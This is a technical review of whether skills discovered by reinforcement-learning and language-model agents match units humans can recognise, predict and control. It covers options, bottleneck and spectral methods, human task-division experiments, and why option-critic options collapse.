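# Do automatically discovered skills correspond to concepts humans can inspect?

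## What a discovered skill is, and what it means to inspect one

In research on artificial agents, a skill is a reusable behaviour made up of more than one action, such as opening a door or crossing a room. Engineers can specify skills by hand or build learning systems that discover them. Unlike hand-made skills, discovered skills may not match the ones a person would pick out when dividing up the same task, and a person may not be able to use them to see what the system is doing and correct it.

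*π0.5* (2025) describes a household robot with two arms on a wheeled base, controlled by a model that the company Physical Intelligence trained. Fifty times a second, the model outputs 18 or 19 numbers that set the arm joints, the grippers, the height of the torso and the speed of the base. If the robot takes two minutes to fetch a cup, the model issues 6,000 of these commands, and someone who read them all would learn very little about what the robot was doing. The errand can also be described in steps: go to the counter, pick up the cup, carry it to the table, set it down. The model works at both levels. Given the request "place the dishes in the sink", it first generates a short phrase such as "pick up the cup", then computes motor commands from that phrase, the camera images and the robot's joint readings. It doesn't use the original request in the second computation, so a person who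 reads the phrase sees the only instruction used to compute the motor commands.

Such phrases are useful to people. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), a report on a successor model, describes how a person can coach the robot through a new job, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, by giving it one step at a time in words. But the steps came from people. For π0.5, human annotators cut the recordings into subtasks and described each one. If the learning system made its own cuts instead, "pick up the cup" might not be among the results. The system might produce a unit that runs from halfway through the reach to halfway through the lift, or one that covers every motion of the left arm, and either could work well for the robot.

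### Options and the four rooms

The precise terms for this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. A state is the situation at a given moment, such as where the robot, the cup and the door are. An action is the smallest choice open to the agent, such as one motor command. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A reward is a number the environment returns after each action, and the agent tries to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

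Every action in this scheme lasts one time step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) added options, which can last longer. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option, the policy π picks the actions while it runs, and the termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In the paper's example of an option for opening a door, I contains the states in which a door is present, π has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and β ends the option when the door is open. When an option stops, the agent chooses another. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step.

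Their best-known illustration is a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways, which they call hallways. From any cell the agent can try to move up, down, left or right. The move succeeds with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent slips in one of the other three directions. Sutton and colleagues gave each room two options, one for each doorway leading out of it, for eight in all. Each option can be described as "go to this doorway". Its policy follows the shortest path to that doorway while keeping clear of the other one. Its initiation set is the room plus the other doorway, and β is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere outside.

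The benefit shows up in planning. The agent estimates how good each cell is by repeating the update

Vₖ(s) = maxₒ [ r(s, o) + Σₛ′ p(s, o, s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where r(s, o) is the reward to expect while option o runs from state s, and p(s, o, s′) is the probability that it ends in s′, discounted for the time it takes. With single moves and a goal in one of the doorways, correct values spread outward by one cell per round, and after two rounds most cells still had a value of zero. With the doorway options, one round gave correct values throughout the rooms next to the goal, and a second round finished the grid. The advantage depends on where the goal lies, however. When Sutton and colleagues put it in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never complete the task, because they only ever lead to doorways. The agent then needed single moves as well.

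The researchers built all eight options by hand, so the fact that "go to the doorway" sounds like ordinary directions is not evidence that options are readable by nature. The definition of an option doesn't require that anyone be able to name it. A policy that moves the robot slightly left and stops at each step with probability 0.4 also satisfies the definition. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines option discovery as the problem of constructing a set of such triples by algorithm. The definition doesn't specify which triples a good algorithm should return.

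### Codes and written procedures

Many discovery methods drop most of this structure and keep a policy with an extra input, π(a | s, z). The probability of action a depends on the state s and a code z, which may be a whole number or a list of numbers. One network holds all the skills, and z determines which one the agent performs. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) draws a code at random at the start of each episode (one trial from start to reset) and holds it until the end. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) does the same, and both methods learn without reward or example behaviour.

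A skill of this sort can start anywhere and ends only when the episode does, so it has no beginning or end of its own to compare with those of a human step. It also has no name. Eysenbach and colleagues list running, hopping and flipping among the behaviours of their simulated bodies, but during training the network had only the code, not those words.

Language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and acts through software, use a different kind of skill. A written skill is a procedure stored as text or code that the agent can load and follow. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it by four components: a condition that determines when the skill applies, a policy, a condition for stopping, and an interface consisting of a name, inputs and outputs through which the agent calls it. The paper itself matches the first three to Sutton's triple. Because the definition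 adds an interface, every written skill has at least a name from the start.

Their definition also distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memories. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it, such as a web search or a command that closes the robot's gripper. A plan breaks down one task on one occasion, so "first the cup, then the saucer" is no use tomorrow if the saucer is gone. A memory records an event or a fact, such as that the cups are in the left cupboard. Fetching a cup is a skill because the agent can do it again on other days, it involves choices along the way, and it has conditions for starting and stopping. A skill may call tools, and a plan may select skills.

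A written skill can be very simple. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the standard for a widely used format, requires only a folder containing a text file with a name, a description and instructions. The description can be up to 1,024 characters long and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. An agent loads only the names and descriptions at start-up and reads the instructions after it has chosen a skill, so the description serves as an initiation set. No field corresponds to β, so any stopping rule has to be in the free text of the instructions. People write many of these files, and those, like the doorway options, are not discovered skills. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which introduced the format, expresses the hope that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

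### Where discovered skills come from

Discovered skills come from four main sources. Some systems learn options while learning a rewarded task, adjusting them in whatever way raises the reward. A known hazard is that one option grows to cover the whole task or every option shrinks to a single step. Other systems have no task reward and instead reward the agent for diverse behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to guess the skill's code from the states the agent visits, and reward the agent when the guess is right, which raises the mutual information between codes and states. A third group starts from recorded behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives SPiRL and OPAL as examples. Both learn a space of codes from existing recordings, and reinforcement learning then chooses among codes instead of raw actions. The fourth source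 is language models. Jiang and colleagues describe how Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, treats a successful solution to a new task as a candidate for a library of skills stored as program code.

### Three tests

In one sense, a person can inspect a skill if they can read it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of skill libraries for language-model agents, sorts skills by whether a person can audit them as text. Programs and instruction files qualify, while skills stored as adjustments to a network's weights do not. This division is useful, but readability is a weak standard for inspection. A person can read every line of an instruction file and still be wrong about what the agent will do with it, and an unreadable code may drive a behaviour that anyone could describe after watching it briefly. From here on, "inspect" has a more demanding meaning, which consists of three tests.

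The recognition test is whether people can say what a skill is by observing it, so it is limited by what they can observe. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an onlooker cannot tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup does not move, so they had their discriminator identify skills from states rather than actions.

A skill passes the prediction test if the description people arrive at lets them predict what it will do in situations they have not yet seen. Researchers who study model explanations call the underlying idea simulatability, the degree to which someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked users to predict a model's behaviour on edited versions of its inputs, which is called counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, users predict the output for a given input. Counterfactual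 simulation is more informative for skills, for example when people predict what a skill will do in the same kitchen with the cup upside down. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adds a distinction between generality and precision. An explanation is general if it allows predictions about unseen cases at all, and precise if those predictions are correct. "Helps with PDFs", which Agent Skills gives as an example of a poor description, is true but fails on generality because nobody could use it to predict what the skill will do.

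A fair prediction test also needs a baseline, because people can often guess what a robot in a kitchen will do without any description. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore runs its prediction test, called forward simulation, in two phases to see whether users predict better once they have the explanation. The problem is worse when a language model replaces the human predictor. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can make its predictions without using the explanation.

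In the control test, someone intervenes by switching the code, editing the file or deleting the option, then checks whether the agent's behaviour changes as the description implies.

A skill can easily pass the recognition test and fail the prediction test. Suppose the household robot has discovered a skill that observers unanimously call "open the door". They have watched it forty times, and each time the robot rolled up to a door and extended an arm, and the door swung open away from it. But when a door opens towards the robot, the robot leans on the panel and stays there, and when there is a chair in the corridor, it shoves the chair along. The skill is actually "push whatever is ahead". Observers who adopt that description will predict both incidents correctly, so the fault was in the name rather than the skill. Watching the robot open the same forty doors again would not have revealed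 the error.

Something close to this happens with real models. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) altered a standard set of robot manipulation tasks on which current models, including π0.5, score above 90 percent. One task instructs the robot to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. Anyone watching the original task would have said the robot was "picking up the salad dressing", and that description would have led them to predict the wrong behaviour in both altered scenes. The model learned these behaviours by training on human instructions, so they are not discovered skills. If anything, that makes the case more worrying, because the human label was part of the training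 and still did not describe what the model had learned.

A skill can also pass the prediction test and fail the control test. Suppose the robot runs code 4 whenever it carries a full cup, and moves slowly and smoothly when it does. Observers describe code 4 as "carry without spilling" and correctly predict that the robot will slow down with a bowl of soup and speed up with an empty mug. An engineer who wants a faster robot then replaces code 4 with code 7, which accompanies brisk movement, but the robot carries the full cup as slowly as before. The motor policy reads the liquid level directly from the camera and ignores the code, which the rest of the system happens to set to 4 on the same occasions. The description helped observers predict the robot's behaviour but didn't help the engineer change it. In the terms of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, it supported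 simulation but wasn't faithful, because it wasn't consistent with the process by which the model decides.

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad-dressing instruction with strings such as "xxx", the arm still reached for the bottle along nearly the same path. A robot that ignores its instruction looks the same as one that obeys it until someone changes the words. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms far more successfully than π0.5 did, so the defect is not inherent in this type of model. Whether a label controls behaviour therefore has to be tested in each system.

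### What would count as a match

A discovered skill can match a human unit (a step, subgoal or category that people pick out and name) in several ways. It may start and stop where a person would divide the behavior. The agent may use it on occasions that people would also group together. Or it may keep the same meaning across settings, so that a skill that fetches cups in one kitchen also fetches cups in the next.

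A robot's skills can easily match human concepts in one of these respects but not another. A robot might switch skills when its fingers close on a cup and again when the cup touches the table, which is where a person marking up the video would put the cuts. Yet it may use the same code for closing its fingers on a cup and on a drawer handle, which people would file under "pick up" and "open". Another robot might separate grasping from carrying, as people do, but misplace the boundary by always switching half a second late, with the cup already in the air. Stability can fail too, as when a code that takes the robot to the kitchen in one flat produces the same two left turns in another and takes it to the bathroom. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar failure by moving the target object from its usual place. For two of the models, success fell to zero once the shift exceeded 0.2 of the benchmark's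 distance units, and for π0.5 this happened at roughly 0.4. The arm kept heading for the remembered location, so what looked like "reach for the bottle" was "reach for this spot". A high boundary score would not have revealed this, and boundary scores can't be applied to the skills of Eysenbach and colleagues, which each last a whole episode.

There are decent reasons to expect some agreement between discovered skills and human concepts. People and agents face many of the same obstacles. Klissarov and colleagues describe a family of methods that look for bottlenecks, small regions an agent must pass through to reach a larger one, such as a doorway, or the key that unlocks the later levels of a video game. An algorithm can find these without human labels, from a record of which states lead to which others, and people mention the same doorways when giving directions. People and agents also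 both have to simplify long tasks. An agent that plans with options may need only a handful of decisions to cover hundreds of actions, and Jiang and colleagues compare written skills to chunking, the way human experts compress a procedure of many steps into one retrievable unit.

It is doubtful how far this applies to machines, because there are many ways to economise and machines have different constraints from people. A robot doesn't need units that fit into a sentence, and the usual training objectives don't reward them. Klissarov and colleagues list the properties that discovery methods seek, including good task performance, diverse behaviour, accurate reconstruction of recordings, exploration and transfer to new tasks. They count interpretability among the potential benefits of the whole approach, but they assess fifteen families of methods on exploration, transfer and credit assignment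 (working out which earlier decisions led to a result), not on interpretability. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that skills a discriminator can tell apart are "not necessarily diverse in a semantically meaningful way". Sutton and colleagues had already noted that an agent can eventually do just as well with single actions, so a system rewarded only for the task has no lasting need of skills, let alone skills that people would name. Language models are a partial exception, since they learned from text in which people name their own steps, and their written skills are likely to use familiar words. Those words help people recognise a skill, but a familiar name isn't enough to establish what the skill does, as in the example of the forty doors.

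## How people divide tasks, and which algorithms divide them the same way

Comparing a discovered skill with a human unit requires evidence of which units people use. Asking people about familiar jobs isn't enough, because someone who divides making tea into boiling, pouring and steeping may only be repeating words they have heard. Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing a place whose parts have no agreed names, letting people learn to navigate it, and testing which spots they treat as steps on a journey.

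In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) had forty participants learn a town of ten locations, arranged in two clusters joined by a single link. Participants saw the locations only as icons, never on a map. For 40 to 55 minutes, they practised picking out the three neighbours of whichever location was highlighted. The researchers then told them that they would make deliveries between random locations, with a reward for using the fewest steps, and asked where they wanted a bus stop that they could jump to from anywhere. After adjustment for chance, participants made one of the two locations at the ends of the link their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other locations. Nothing else distinguished these two, since every location had three neighbours and came up about equally often in training.

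Asking people about bus stops can prompt them to think about central places, so two further experiments left that question out. In the first, ten participants learned a town of 19 locations and then clicked on the locations along a shortest route, in any order. They tended to click first on the bottleneck, the location that joined the two halves of the town. In the second, another 21 participants judged whether a given location lay on the way from one place to another. They were right 98 percent of the time and answered faster when the location was the bottleneck. Both groups saw a map at intervals, so these results show that people plan with a bottleneck once they know about it. The evidence that people can find one unaided comes from the bus-stop experiment.

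In a fourth experiment, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three posts. Some of its problems have two equally short solutions, one that moves the largest disc once and one that moves it twice. If people plan the largest disc's position first, they should prefer to move it once. Seventeen people usually did, which is more than the seven who usually did the opposite but less than half the group.

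Solway and colleagues also proposed that the best division is the one that lets an agent find the right behaviour with the fewest trial-and-error attempts, on average, across all the tasks it may face. In a grid of rooms, the best division by this standard divides tasks at the doorways. A simulated agent given a poor division, with ready-made routines for reaching the corners of rooms, learned more slowly than an agent with no routines.

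### Counting shortest paths

A bottleneck can be defined precisely on a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. The nodes might be locations in a town or, for a reinforcement-learning agent, states, with a link wherever one action leads from one state to another. In one graph of seven nodes, A, B and C form a triangle, E, F and G form another, and D stands between them with links only to C and E.

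The betweenness centrality of a node v is

b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of other nodes s and t, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v. Each pair in this small graph has exactly one shortest path, so b(v) is a simple count. D lies on the path from each of A, B and C to each of E, F and G, which makes 9. C lies on the paths from A and B to each of D, E, F and G, which makes 8, and E also scores 8 by symmetry. The other four nodes score 0. A cruder measure, degree centrality, just counts a node's links. It puts C and E, with three each, ahead of D, with two.

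Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, offered a reason why people might favour nodes like D. A subgoal, in their theory, is worth having if it makes planning cheaper without making the route much longer. Suppose a planner sets out from s towards a subgoal z and, after a run-time t, produces a route π. The leg is worth

R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) · (−|π| − t),

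which averages over the routes and run-times the planner might produce and counts both long routes and long computations as costs. A trip to a goal g can go through any subgoals in a set Z, or through none:

U(s, g) = max [ R(s, z) + U(z, g) ], over every z in Z and g itself, with U(g, g) = 0.

The value of the whole division is the average over the trips that come up, where p(s, g) is the probability of each:

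V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) · U(s, g).

Suppose planning time doubles with every extra move the planner must look ahead, so a trip of d moves takes d units of time to make and 2ᵈ to plan. Going from A to G in the seven-node graph takes four moves, for a total time of 4 + 16 = 20. With D as a subgoal, the planner solves two legs of two moves each, and the total drops to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If all trips are equally likely, V is −8.5 with no subgoal, −6.6 with D, −7.1 with C or E, and still −8.5 with A, which never helps. Betweenness ranks these nodes in the same order.

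The order depends on the planner, though. Correa and colleagues found the closest match to betweenness with iterative deepening, a search that looks one move ahead, then two, and so on until it reaches the goal. When they replaced it with a planner that moves at random, the best subgoals followed degree centrality instead, so in the small graph they would be C and E.

### Testing the rival accounts

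Solway's ten-location town could not distinguish this theory from its competitors, because nearly every theory predicts that people will divide a task at an obvious bottleneck. Correa and colleagues therefore computed each theory's predictions for all 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes, many of which have no clear bottleneck. They then randomly chose 30 of the 1,676 graphs that suited an experiment. They kept 806 of the 952 people who finished the experiment, excluding those who had not learned to navigate efficiently.

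Each participant made 30 trips through one graph. Its locations appeared as icons placed at random around a circle, so distance on the screen did not indicate distance in the graph. During a trip, participants saw only the links from their current location; between trips, they saw all the links. Short filler trips evened out how often people visited each location. For each of ten trips, participants then said which location they would visit along the way and which they would set as a subgoal. At the end, they chose one location for instant teleportation.

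The researchers fitted a regression for each account to test how well it predicted the answers. Besides their own theory and Solway's, they tested the account in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020), in which people infer groups of locations with many links within each group and few between groups. The figures below are likelihood-ratio statistics, which measure how much better each account predicted the answers than random guessing would. Higher is better within each column.

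| Account of how people choose | Subgoal question | Along-the-way question | Teleport question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| V(Z) with iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| V(Z) with breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Solway's optimal division | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Tomov's inferred groups | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often the person had visited | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
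| Degree centrality | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Spectral cut of the graph | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| V(Z) with a random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness fit participants' answers best on all three questions, and fit them better than the theory that was meant to explain it. Correa and colleagues therefore suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut for the full calculation. It is unclear how they do this, because exact betweenness requires every shortest path in the graph, and a model in which people recall the places they visited most fits the answers much less well. The spectral cut, which splits a graph in two at its weakest point, did worse than its score suggests. Its average coefficient was negative on both trip questions, so participants tended to avoid the nodes it favoured. An algorithm that is good at finding obvious bottlenecks can therefore still disagree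 with people about less obvious ones.

Participants named these subgoals in answer to questions, and the answers are less closely linked to the routes they walked. Correa and colleagues looked at trips that a participant had both walked and answered questions about, and that had several equally short routes. Participants' routes passed through the subgoal they later named in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with the 70.5 percent expected if they had chosen at random among the shortest routes. The difference is statistically reliable but small. The two measurements came minutes apart, and participants were still learning the graph while they walked, which may have weakened the relationship. The result is still a useful benchmark for machines, because even a person's own account of their subgoals helps only modestly to predict their route.

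### Units that people reuse

Besides places, people name many patterns of action that they repeat in different places, such as chopping one tomato after another. To make such patterns visible, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, had people write their plans as programs. In the game Lightbot, a player directs a robot across a grid to switch on all the lights, using five basic instructions (walk, jump, turn left, turn right, activate light) and up to four subroutines, which are named sequences that the player can call again. The study recruited 193 people and analysed the 171 with little or no training in programming. Each participant got ten puzzles and earned more money for shorter programs.

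Participants preferred programs that reused a subroutine more often, even when another program was as short or shorter. In one puzzle, many wrote a subroutine for "walk, walk, walk, activate light" and called it three times. Few wrote an equally long program that moved the robot fewer steps but called its subroutine only twice. In another puzzle, the popular program reused its subroutine more often but was longer than the alternative, so participants who wrote it gave up money.

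Correa and colleagues modelled this with a rule that makes a subroutine more likely to be used again the more often it has been used. After n subroutine calls, the next call goes to an existing subroutine k with probability nₖ / (n + α), where nₖ is the number of times it has already appeared, and to a new one with probability α / (n + α). If α is 1 and all three calls so far went to the same subroutine, the next call has a three-in-four chance of going to it too. The researchers compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better. Random choice scored 43,419, a preference for short programs 33,582, a preference for few robot steps 31,769, and the reuse model 26,987. A model combining reuse with a preference for few steps did best, at 25,680. The interface may have encouraged people to use subroutines. The researchers also tidied just over half of the programs before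 the analysis, but the comparison gave similar results without the tidying.

This finding matters for machine skills because a graph of states doesn't contain the pattern. The three stretches where the robot walks and lights a lamp lie in separate parts of the graph, so an algorithm that counts paths treats them as unrelated. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own model, which represents every state separately even though most buildings repeat the same rooms and hallways.

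### Bottlenecks and clusters in option discovery

Reinforcement learning researchers were using these quantities before psychologists tested them on people. Klissarov and colleagues trace this work to McGovern and Barto (2001), who gave each state a high score if it occurred on the agent's successful runs and not on its failed ones, then trained an option to reach the high-scoring states. A doorway scores well because every successful run must pass through it. This method requires someone to label which runs succeeded. Stolle and Precup later removed that requirement by looking for states that recur across many different tasks, which is close to counting shortest paths if the agent solves its tasks efficiently.

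Şimşek and Barto (2008) used betweenness itself, but weighted each pair's contribution by the reward the agent expects to collect on the way from s to t, so a crossing on a route with little expected reward counts for little. With equal weights, this is the same measure that later fitted Correa's participants best. In this case, the algorithm and people who knew nothing of it pick out the same places. An option that ends at such a place is also easy to describe, as "go to the crossing", and an observer can see where it ends.

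People don't use only one scale, however. They say "go to the kitchen" and also "go to the sink". Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, build skills at several scales by grouping states into clusters that maximise a quantity called modularity,

Σ (eᵢᵢ − ρaᵢ²).

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all links that lie inside cluster i, aᵢ is the share that touch it, and ρ sets how strongly modularity penalises large clusters. The algorithm starts with every state in its own cluster and moves states into neighbouring clusters as long as this raises modularity. It then treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process, producing successively coarser maps. At every level, a skill takes the agent from one cluster to a neighbouring one.

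Some of the discovered clusters and skills resemble the way a person would describe the task. In the Tower of Hanoi, the top level has three clusters, one for each position of the largest disc. Solway and colleagues had derived the same division, and many of their participants seemed to use it. In a grid of rooms, the third level gives each room its own cluster. The levels around it are harder to name, since the fourth joins two of the rooms and the first two split each room into pieces. In a taxi game, the top-level skills amount to "drive to the passenger and pick them up". But one cluster contains both the states where the passenger is riding and those where the passenger has arrived, so no skill at that level corresponds to delivering the passenger, which is surely the step a person would mention first.

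Evans and Şimşek state that the hierarchy "closely matches human intuition", but they didn't ask people to divide the same environments, and the clusters change with the setting ρ. At a high setting, the Tower of Hanoi breaks into many groups of three states, and lower settings add coarser levels on top. If someone chooses ρ because the clusters look sensible, part of the match comes from that choice. The agent's success doesn't show that its skills match human ones either. In all the main test environments except the Tower of Hanoi, an agent with these multi-level skills learned clearly faster than one whose options led to high-betweenness states, even though betweenness best predicted people's subgoals.

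### Directions of slow spread

Spectral methods use the same graph to find different behaviours. They start from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which states connect to which. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every state, and those with small eigenvalues assign similar numbers to neighbouring states. An agent that moves at random takes longest to spread along these eigenvectors. An eigenoption, as Klissarov and colleagues describe it, gives the agent a reward of e(s′) − e(s) for each move from s to s′, where e(s) is the number the eigenvector assigns to state s. The agent moves towards states with higher numbers and stops when it expects no further gain from any action.

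In the seven-node graph, the slowest-varying nontrivial eigenvector is zero at D, positive on one side and negative on the other, with its extremes at A and B and at F and G. An eigenoption that starts at A therefore runs through C, D and E and stops at F or G. Some methods use the eigenvector's change of sign to identify D as the bottleneck, but the eigenoption passes through D without stopping. An observer could fairly describe the eigenoption as "go to the far end of the other side" and predict its behaviour from most starting points, although people don't normally give directions that way.

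Later eigenvectors rise and fall several times across the environment, so a person would struggle to describe where their options lead without looking at the numbers. In versions for large environments, an option may stop with a fixed probability at every step, so even an option with a clear direction has no characteristic end point. These difficulties don't defeat the methods' purpose, which is to get an agent quickly to places it would seldom reach by chance, and a far corner serves that purpose better than a doorway in the middle.

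### Networks trained only on shortest paths

People wrote a measure of structure into all these methods. A more demanding test of convergence is whether a learning system comes to favour the same places as people without being told to look for them. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, to produce a shortest path from a start node to a goal node. They used the 30 graphs from the 2023 experiment, with ten relabelled copies of each, and another 50 graphs of 15 nodes each. When several paths tied for shortest, the training procedure picked one at random, so no individual problem taught the network to favour busy nodes.

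On trips not seen in training, a network that generated one node at a time found a correct path 80 percent of the time. When it had a choice, it still picked the path with the highest average betweenness more often than chance. The effect was small but consistent across training runs. It also appeared in an older type of network and, when the researchers supplied a list of links as input, on graphs new to the network. Adding filler trips to even out how often each node appeared did not remove the effect.

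The preference for busy nodes rose sharply early in training, then declined but stayed above chance. Li and McClelland's explanation is that busy nodes occur in the answers to many problems, so a network that has learned little else can often be right by predicting them. It even inserts them in paths where they don't belong. As it learns the exceptions, it relies on them less often as a default prediction. If people learn the same way, their preference for crossings should also fade as they get to know a place. Li and McClelland leave testing this to future experiments.

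Networks in two control conditions showed no preference for busy nodes. One group learned from random walks and produced valid walks, sometimes even a shortest path. The other learned Hamiltonian paths, which visit every node exactly once. Knowing the layout is therefore not enough to produce the preference. The match with people appears when a system has to travel efficiently on many different trips, and in these experiments the training data imposed that requirement directly by supplying correct answers. Many discovery methods have no such requirement. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues, for example, rewards an agent for behaviours that a discriminator can tell apart, whether or not they use the crossings that save time.

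A network can also favour a place without having it as a subgoal. The networks contain no separate piece that begins at one node and ends at another, so there is nothing a person could pick out and switch off. Li and McClelland looked for something closer to a subgoal in a second network, which fills in the blanks of a path in order of its certainty. If it planned as Solway's participants did, it would have filled in the crossing first, but it tended to fill in low-betweenness nodes first and last, and high-betweenness nodes midway. It did resemble people in which nodes it treated as important, giving high-betweenness nodes a high total probability of appearing somewhere on the path, but it spread that probability over several positions.

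### Beyond small maps

The evidence that people and algorithms agree comes from environments with 8, 10 or 19 locations, which participants could learn almost completely in an hour or less. Klissarov and colleagues note that most bottleneck methods struggle in large or continuous environments because they need an explicit graph. Evans and Şimşek built one for a ball rolling among obstacles by sampling 4,000 positions and linking nearby ones, and the resulting clusters reflected the gaps between the obstacles. Two numbers describe the ball's position, so closeness is easy to define. For a robot that sees a kitchen through cameras, someone must first decide which images count as neighbours, and that decision may determine where the bottlenecks appear.

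In the 2023 theory a subgoal is also a single state, so it can't represent "holding the cup", which covers countless positions of the arm, fingers and cup. Options can end in any of a set of states, which suits such a step better, but Correa and colleagues used only single states because finding the right sets remains hard. Their results therefore support the claim that people choose crossings on a map, but provide much less evidence about how people divide manual tasks.

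People also differ in how they divide the same task, so there is no single human division for an algorithm to match. When Correa and colleagues compared each participant's choices with those of everyone who had learned the same graph, the average correlation was 0.71 for the subgoal question, 0.63 for the along-the-way question and 0.37 for the teleportation question. The last figure is noisier because they asked that question only once per person. The Lightbot players likewise differed in how much they would lengthen a program to reuse a subroutine. Which subgoals are useful also depends on the trips people make. If every trip in the seven-node graph stayed within the triangle A, B, C, no route would pass through D, and a person who knew this would have no use for D as a subgoal. An algorithm that gives all trips equal weight would still propose it.

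## Options learned from reward, and how they lose their structure

Graph methods look for a property their designers chose in advance, such as a bottleneck. Another approach specifies only the reward and lets options take whatever form increases it. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how to do this with the same kind of trial-and-error updates that train an ordinary policy. A person chooses the number of options but doesn't need to supply subgoals, demonstrations or extra rewards. Agents trained this way learn their tasks, but their options often lose their structure during training, which leaves little for a person to inspect.

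### What option-critic learns

Option-critic simultaneously adjusts the policy inside each option, each option's termination condition β, and a policy over options, which picks the next option whenever one stops. Any option may start in any state, so the method learns no initiation sets. The "critic" is a set of value estimates that guide these adjustments. Q(s, o) is the total reward the agent expects from state s onwards while running option o, and V(s) is the total it expects if it chooses an option afresh in s. Both give later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones.

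When the agent arrives in a new state s′ with option o running, it either continues or stops and chooses again. The value of arriving there is therefore

U(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) · Q(s′, o) + β(s′) · V(s′),

and the value of taking action a in state s while o runs is

Q(s, o, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · U(o, s′),

where γ, a number just below 1, discounts the future.

Training repeats a short cycle. The agent takes an action from the running option's policy, observes the reward and the next state, and corrects its value estimates. It then changes the parameters θ of the option's policy in the direction

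Σ (∂π(a | s, o) / ∂θ) · Q(s, o, a),

summed over the actions, which makes the more valuable actions more likely. Because these values include everything that happens after the option ends, this update trains the option for the whole task and gives it no goal of its own. Finally, the agent changes the parameters ϑ of the termination condition in the direction

−(∂β(s′) / ∂ϑ) · A(s′, o), where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′).

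A is the advantage of continuing the option over choosing again. A positive advantage lowers β, so the option lasts longer, and a negative one raises it. This follows from the formula for U, where increasing β shifts weight from Q to V.

In an early experiment, Bacon and colleagues trained agents in the four rooms with the goal in the east doorway, then moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room. Option-critic recovered faster than two agents that used only single actions. With four or eight options, terminations seemed to occur near the doorways, where Sutton and colleagues had placed them by hand. In Atari video games, however, the researchers noticed that the termination update tended to make options shorter over time.

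### Why options collapse

Suppose the running option has Q = 4.9 in some state, the best alternative has Q = 5.0, and the agent always picks the best option when it chooses. Then V = 5.0 and A = −0.1. Stopping has a slightly higher value than continuing, so the update raises β, and if the gap persists, the option eventually stops in this state every time. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that the gap can come from noise in the value estimates rather than a real difference.

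Noise in the other direction doesn't bring β back down. If the running option is the best one, Q and V are both 5.0 and the advantage is zero. V is by definition the largest of the Q values, so the advantage can never be positive, and the update can raise β but never lower it. It moves towards a rule that, as Liu and Jing (2026) prove in *When Do Options Help?*, ends every option at every step, provided that choosing and stopping rely on the same values. The reward doesn't counteract this drift, because single actions can earn just as much as longer options.

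The same formula produces the opposite failure, in which one option takes over the task, once the agent explores. If the agent picks the better of two options 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, V is the weighted average of their values, 0.95 × 5.0 + 0.05 × 4.9 = 4.995. The better option then has an advantage of +0.005 and the other −0.095, so the update makes the better option run longer and the other stop sooner. Option-critic also trains only the policy of the option that is running, so an option that runs more often improves more, and the agent chooses it more often still. Klissarov and Precup (2021), in *Flexible Option Learning*, call this "rich-get-richer" and consider it the likely cause of degenerate options. Reward doesn't discourage this either, because one policy that covers every state can solve the task alone.

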